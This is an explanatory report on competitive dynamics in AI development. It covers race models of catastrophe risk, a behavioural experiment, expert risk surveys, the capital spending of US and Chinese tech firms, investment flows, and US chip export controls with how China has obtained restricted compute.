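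The fitted κ is not absurd. It means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 and gives it a 55% chance of winning against two rivals who are level with each other. But the results are sensitive to κ. If it is half as large, three labs spend about 8% of their compute on capability research and the risk is 49%.

Gan also refitted the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, still 6.9 times the common rule's, and the rule would cut the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the baseline, but 69% in this milder case. Those shares shrink if labs are first made to count all the hazard they cause, because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders of removing the two, the contest explains 65%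 of the gap in the baseline and 44% in the milder case, so when the danger is moderate, labs race mostly because others bear part of the risk.

The model can't be fitted when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared hazard alone then push labs past 50%, even without a prize. This is a problem because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, though, so the relevant figure should be higher.

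The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that moving quickly greatly reduces exposure, and no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. With κ at its baseline value, labs race at the 95% ceiling for takeoffs of nine or 12 months. The fit also fails if a year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from training new ones.

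The model's results all depend on the assumption that AI gets safer with time. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, V would be negative, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone. Gan set how fast researchers learn to match another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

### When rivals can respond

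In Gan's model, each lab fixes its research share for the whole period, so no lab can reward a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

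The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make endless racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs matter:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β),** racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. This cutoff is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together.
- **Above (1 − g)α,** pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. This cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races on.
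- **Between the two,** both are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before outsiders did, so a hidden lead is a realistic possibility.

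Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model act only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. In a race with repeated rounds, the same knowledge lets a company catch a rival that cheats. Developers release AI systems every few months and react to one another, so the newer theoretical model seems closer to reality in this respect. But it has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real developer does.

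*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

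A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. If nobody builds AGI, the company gets 0. If the company wins, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If a rival wins, it can expect −200, because a catastrophe would hit it anyway. The company would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be the one. As Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

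*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further, arguing that because catastrophe harms everyone equally, it doesn't affect a competitor's choice between moving first and moving second, and only the fear of being second remains. This claim is too strong if a company's own haste makes catastrophe more likely. Each of Gan's three labs still counts a third of the hazard it adds, which is why they stop at 50% of compute instead of the 95% ceiling.

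Models differ on how much one company's restraint would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. In the baseline, they react only if the restraint is large.

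The two models also differ on the effect of extra resources. In Gan's model, labs would use every spare chip to go faster if the hurdle were high enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but in a market with few firms it may also make the outcome safer, because each firm can put more into safety too.

### A race between paid volunteers

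In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 volunteers recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose either "safe" development, which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

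A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose all the points. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe in every round had a 90% chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later. They also expected a separate test of attitudes to risk to predict who would play unsafely, but it didn't.

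They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among those who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

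The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new participants. Even if they hold up, the experiment can't show that competition causes recklessness, because it had no comparison group without rivals. Reckless players in the experiment could ruin only themselves, whereas in the formal models one company's mistake can harm all the companies.

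A volunteer playing for about nine rounds is also not much like a company with a board, lawyers, investors and customers. But the experiment does suggest that people may match a rival's risk-taking even without pressure from investors. If company leaders share that tendency, it could support either of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, since people who copy unsafe moves may copy safe ones too.

### Reasons to doubt the race model

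These models almost entirely leave out customers, who can punish a company for an unsafe product. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will probably switch to another supplier. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that markets give companies a reason to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, but finds this pressure much too weak for catastrophic harm to third parties. The buyer of an AI model may never learn that it helped a stranger build a weapon. A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the careless company would again bear only part of the harm. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction between harm to customers and harm to third parties is sound. Competition can therefore make everyday products safer while making rare disasters more likely.

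Competition doesn't always speed up development, either. Fernández Domingos and Han cite 2005 work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. One common explanation is that companies stop investing when rivals would quickly compete away the profits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that a company may delay a risky product to learn from what happens to a competitor's. In the same paper's model, companies release products prematurely when being first is very profitable, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. So the race model describes one possible result of competition, and which result occurs depends on how much a company gains by being first.

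That gain may be smaller than the competitors believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest once its dangers, including nuclear instability, are counted. On this view developers race by mistake, whereas in the formal models even well-informed companies can get trapped in a race. The size of the prize also matters in those models. When Gan cuts the prize's share of industry value from a half to a quarter and keeps κ fixed, three labs spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%. Trout adds that founders in young industries tend to be overconfident, so some may race because they underestimate the danger or overestimate their own chances.

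Talk of a race can also help to create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh for the concern that race rhetoric undermines cooperation on responsible development. The formal models show two ways this could happen. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race depends on what each expects of the other, so a company that keeps hearing that its rival will never slow down has a reason not to slow down itself. Rhetoric could also raise enmity between teams. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with five teams, μ = 2 and no information, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%.

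AI companies compete for real customers and would keep doing so even if everyone stopped calling it a race. But the prize in a contest between countries is vaguer than market share, and beliefs about it probably depend more on how politicians and executives describe it.

### What experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as developers or states racing for advantage and becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

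The experts rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competitive dynamics will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 7% with practical and affordable countermeasures. That drop was one of the largest in the study. The experts may consider the problem fairly easy to reduce, or the drop may be large only because the first estimate was high.

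"Catastrophic" covered outcomes ranging from more than a million deaths to financial losses above $100 billion, so different experts may have had different ones in mind. They may also have imagined different countermeasures, since the study described the countermeasures in a single sentence. Only experts with relevant knowledge rated each risk. When everyone on the panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

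## How does competition drive investment?

In Gan's model, each lab's compute doubles every six months. Real developers have to buy or rent theirs, usually years before they need it, and they decide how much to order while watching what their rivals order. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. In January, their forecasts totaled about $640 billion.

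### Why companies order so much

More compute has generally produced better models, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a company that stopped investing for two years would face costs four to twelve times as high when it resumed.

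Money can't quickly make up for a late start, because data centres take years to build. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle in September 2025 for computing power that Oracle will start to supply in 2027, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

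If a company orders too many chips, some will lose value while they sit idle. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A chip that sits idle for the first two of those years loses much of its value before it brings in any revenue.

Many executives think ordering too little is a worse mistake than ordering too much. In November, Tencent wrote that a company that doesn't embrace the AI revolution will be overturned, and called this a matter of life and death, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026).

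The evidence that a company can fall behind for good is weaker. DeepSeek caught up with o1 in about four months. Google lost ground and came back with Gemini 4, but it kept buying compute throughout, so its recovery is little evidence that a company could stop buying and still catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that no developer had a "moat", or lasting protection from rivals, and they think the lack of one keeps the race going. But if rivals can always catch up, a lead is worth less than companies' spending on it implies.

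### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth $40 billion. A moderate build-out costs $10 billion and a heavy one costs $15 billion. If both build the same amount, they split the market equally. If one builds more, it takes three-quarters. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B builds moderately | B builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds moderately** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 15 |
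| **A builds heavily** | A: 15, B: 0 | A: 5, B: 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns $5 billion more by building heavily, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build heavily and earn $5 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had held back.

The result depends on the size of the market, M. Building heavily costs an extra $5 billion and always wins an extra quarter of the market, so it is more profitable than building moderately whenever M is above $20 billion. If both companies build heavily, each earns M/2 − $15 billion, which is a loss whenever M is below $30 billion. In a $24 billion market, each would lose $3 billion if both built heavily, but a company that built moderately while its rival built heavily would lose $4 billion.

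Leaving the market would be better than either, but it is easier for a newcomer than for a company that has signed contracts or has an older business to protect. Google's search revenue growth, for example, fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is taking its search users.

Heavy building can also enlarge the market by, for instance, making new products possible. If the market grew from $40 billion to more than $50 billion as a result, both companies would earn more than if they had both held back, and there would be no dilemma. Whether the real boom is wasteful depends largely on which of these markets the companies are in, and nobody knows that yet.

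### Spending in the autumn of 2026

The four American companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Chinese companies' spending also rose quickly, from a much lower level.

| Company | Third-quarter capital expenditure | Change on a year earlier | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion in 2026, "meaningfully more" in 2027 |
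| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion in 2026, a significant increase in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | About $170 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Tencent | about $12 billion | +527% | Near its peak through 2027 |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | +60% | Heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028 |
| ByteDance | not published | not published | Up to $70 billion in 2026, perhaps $100 billion in 2027 |

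Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry agrees to slow down. ByteDance's figures are the least certain in the table because they come from unnamed people who described plans still under discussion, as 丁 (2026) reports in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*.

Tencent's jump in capital expenditure exaggerates how much new computing power it gained. The company made large advance payments under long-term contracts, and its managers expect these payments to decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Capital expenditure also covers more than AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of it. Tencent's total includes land and offices, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

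Alibaba had promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years, and spent over 118 billion in the two quarters to September. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that its chief executive, Wu Yongming, now says it may lower its long-term targets. Wu cited changes in the rules on computing power around the world, including new export controls, so his statement isn't evidence that Alibaba has lost interest in the race.

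### What investors have put into developers

Developers without a profitable parent company depend on investors. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of $93.5 billion. *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation* (Blake, 2026) puts the amount raised at $107 billion, including a private sale at the same time. The shares opened 34% above the offer price.

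Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is the offer price multiplied by all the shares, including those that staff and others have a right to receive. Investors paid that price for only about 7% of the company, so the valuation reflects their expectations rather than money Anthropic can spend.

OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion in March 2025, and a year later it was worth $852 billion. xAI no longer has its own valuation. Its parent, SpaceX, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), but SpaceX also has to spend that money on rockets and satellites.

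Chinese developers raise far less. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised well under $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, months before it announced K3. In September Z.ai began raising another $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

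Adding these sums to capital expenditure would count some money twice. When Anthropic raises money and spends it on computing from Amazon, the same dollars may help pay for Amazon's next data centre.

### How much China really spends

Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion it counted in Chinese ones. The count covers private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few very large deals dominate the count. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round that year together came to more than four times the Chinese total.

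The 23-to-one comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out most of the ways China pays for AI. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance finance their models from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. American technology companies also fund AI from their other businesses, so it is fairer to compare capital expenditure in both countries. If ByteDance spends the full $70 billion and Alibaba and Tencent repeat their third-quarter spending in the fourth, the three will have spent at least $132 billion in 2026, even without counting Alibaba's first quarter. The four American companies will have spent about five and a half times as much, which is still a large lead but far smaller than 23 to one.

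The count also excludes state money. Chinese governments invest through guidance funds, which are meant to both earn a return and advance official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Spread over 24 years, the AI share comes to less than $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment would cut the American lead from 23-to-1 to about 14-to-1. If the funds had invested all of it in the last ten of those years, the lead would be about 9-to-1.

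In March 2025 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's planning agency, announced a state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The commonly cited $138 billion is the total the government hopes to attract over 20 years, including money from local governments and private investors. Spread evenly, that would be about $7 billion a year across several industries.

Local governments also help with running costs. Some cities, including Shanghai, issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. A national plan from 2022 steers data centres towards western regions with cheap electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. This help lowers the price of each chip-hour but is hard to measure because it does not appear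 in any investment total.

The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The two governments' totals aren't directly comparable, because a guidance fund buys a stake that it may later sell, while a government contract buys a service. But American developers depend much more on private investors.

### Where the money comes from

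Until recently, the four large American companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their operations. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the increase in spending alone will be more than four times their current free cash flow, so they will need much higher profits or outside funding.

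ByteDance is in a similar position. It made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, its profit for the full year would cover little more than half of the spending under discussion. It set out to borrow $20 billion, and in September it arranged to borrow $29.6 billion at only 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Alibaba sold shares instead, raising HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) in August.

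Companies can also get others to build for them. Meta has agreed to invest about $8 billion, or 20%, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Its partners will pay the rest, and Meta will rent the data centres from 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These commitments don't count as capital expenditure yet, but they limit how far Alphabet can cut back if demand is lower than expected.

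The most controversial method is for a supplier to invest in its own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips in its data centres. Two months later Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

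Such deals can make sense because a supplier with spare cash helps a customer grow and shares in the profit if it succeeds. But they also make it hard to tell how much demand comes from people who use AI and how much comes from the investment. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into a developer that then spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales even though no money came from outside the two companies. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and its investment.

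### How much revenue would make it pay

A rough calculation gives the scale. To recover a cost C over n years with a yearly return r, an owner needs an annual payment of

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The middle of the American forecast for 2026 is $730 billion. If companies divide it as Alphabet does, 65% goes to equipment that lasts six years and the rest to buildings. If the buildings last 20 years and investors want a 10% return, the companies have to earn $109 billion a year on the equipment and $30 billion on the buildings, or $139 billion in total. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the companies need about $280 billion a year in additional revenue to justify what they spent in 2026.

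If competition makes the equipment obsolete after three years instead of six, the figure rises to about $440 billion. Under the original assumptions, spending $1 trillion in 2027 would require another $380 billion a year. The estimate is too high to the extent that the money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

For Google, at least, revenue of this size seems possible. By the same method, Alphabet's spending of roughly $200 billion for 2026 would require about $76 billion a year in revenue. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled from $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to the same quarter a year later, an increase equivalent to at least $60 billion a year. But earlier spending made some of that growth possible, and some of the revenue comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money.

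### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble argue that companies have committed to spending far more than their AI revenue can currently cover. Anthropic is the clearest example. Blake reports that its prospectus listed over $900 billion of compute commitments and a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026. The loss may include accounting charges that used no cash, so the cash shortfall may have been smaller. The $107 billion Anthropic raised in November would cover only about an eighth of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

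Some investors are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Tencent and Alibaba have lost 5 trillion yuan of market value since October 2025, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). These falls are ambiguous evidence of a bubble, because investors in a classic bubble ignore costs, and here they are selling shares because of them. Their enthusiasm for Anthropic's shares in November looks more like a bubble.

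The companies reply that customers want more computing than they can supply. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew 48% in the third quarter, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Wu expects Alibaba's spending on AI computing to pay for itself within three years. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

Revenue is growing, but a shortage of capacity shows only that customers want this much computing at today's prices, which investors partly pay. Alibaba is an unusually clear example. Its cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, partly by selling computing to AI developers. The division that makes Alibaba's own models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. If investors stopped covering losses like that, developers would have to charge more or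 buy less computing, and the cloud companies' profits would fall too.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028. That would help companies that buy then but hurt those that bought at 2026 prices and have to compete with rivals using cheaper machines.

The large cloud companies are better placed than the developers because they have other income and can rent the same chips to whichever developer wins. A developer with fixed commitments and no other business has much less room for error, as do its lenders. After a crash, the survivors could buy or rent the unused capacity cheaply, but they would have to do so soon, because most of the money in this boom is going on equipment that lasts about six years. By contrast, the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s boom were still useful decades later.

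## Do controls on chips slow China down?

Alibaba and ByteDance have tens of billions of dollars to spend on computing, but American export controls limit which chips they can buy. The controls have almost certainly left China with less compute than it would otherwise have, although smuggled and rented chips have made up much of the shortfall. It is harder to establish how much this slows Chinese models, and some critics think the controls will eventually strengthen China's own chip industry.

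### Who makes an AI chip

Building an AI cluster takes five main steps, and companies outside China dominate at least the first four.

1. **Design.** Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design others, and Huawei is the leading designer in China.
2. **Lithography.** Machines print the circuit onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.
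3. **Fabrication.** TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI processors. China's SMIC makes advanced chips for Huawei by exposing each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips.
4. **High-bandwidth memory.** Stacks of memory beside the processor keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. China's CXMT is still trying to produce it in volume.
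5. **Assembly.** Factories, nearly all of them in Taiwan, join the processor and memory into one package. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the packages into servers, and data centre operators link thousands of these into a cluster. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips here by connecting more of them.

Most of these companies aren't American, so the United States restricts them through its foreign direct product rules. These rules apply American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses.

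### Four years of rules

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

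TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying those two figures gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. The main export limit was a TPP of 4,800, regardless of how slowly a chip connected to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

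In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. By then, parts made by TSMC had turned up in Huawei's AI chips, so the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories have to make on their customers. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued the same month, would have introduced licensing for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

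The administration also changed its mind about direct sales to China. It stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials now review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review.

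These rules still let a Chinese company rent a restricted chip that stayed abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop that. Its main provisions are:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
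- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American and the exporter reports the sale.
- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories.
- The bureau formally withdraws the unenforced worldwide licensing rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, had 2.7 times that computing power. A cluster just below the threshold could therefore repeat V3's pretraining in about five months, compared with DeepSeek's two. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between connected sites. Unlinked sites are little use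 for training a large model together, but each can answer users' requests on its own.

The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems. A company like ByteDance could presumably keep large clusters abroad to choose which videos people see. It would need a licence to use them for language models instead, but enforcing that requirement would depend on someone detecting the switch.

The effect of this rule depends largely on how strictly the Commerce Department handles applications, and the department seems not to have wanted it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), took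 this as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". The House has also passed a bill on remote access, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

### How much compute each country has

The United States has acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, which implies that the average chip in China has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

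Estimates of China's compute often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000–1.6 million) | Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) |
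| Huawei's production in 2026 | about 155,000–400,000 | Institute for Progress, converted from B300s at 2.5 H100s each |
| All China's compute, including rented | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* |

These figures come from different methods and periods, so the first three don't add up to the fourth. But they suggest the November rule threatens one of China's largest sources of compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half the total.

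Legal purchases have been much smaller. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Grunewald estimated in early November that only about 40,000 had arrived. That is probably too low. Six days later Nvidia reported that in the third quarter alone it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. That would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

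Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Feith, in a Hudson Institute analysis, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's Ascend 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

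Huawei's data centres are also much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing but only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but its chips do less computing with each unit of it.

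### How restricted chips reach China

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of smuggling. Huang (2026) added in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true even if smuggling were happening on a large scale.

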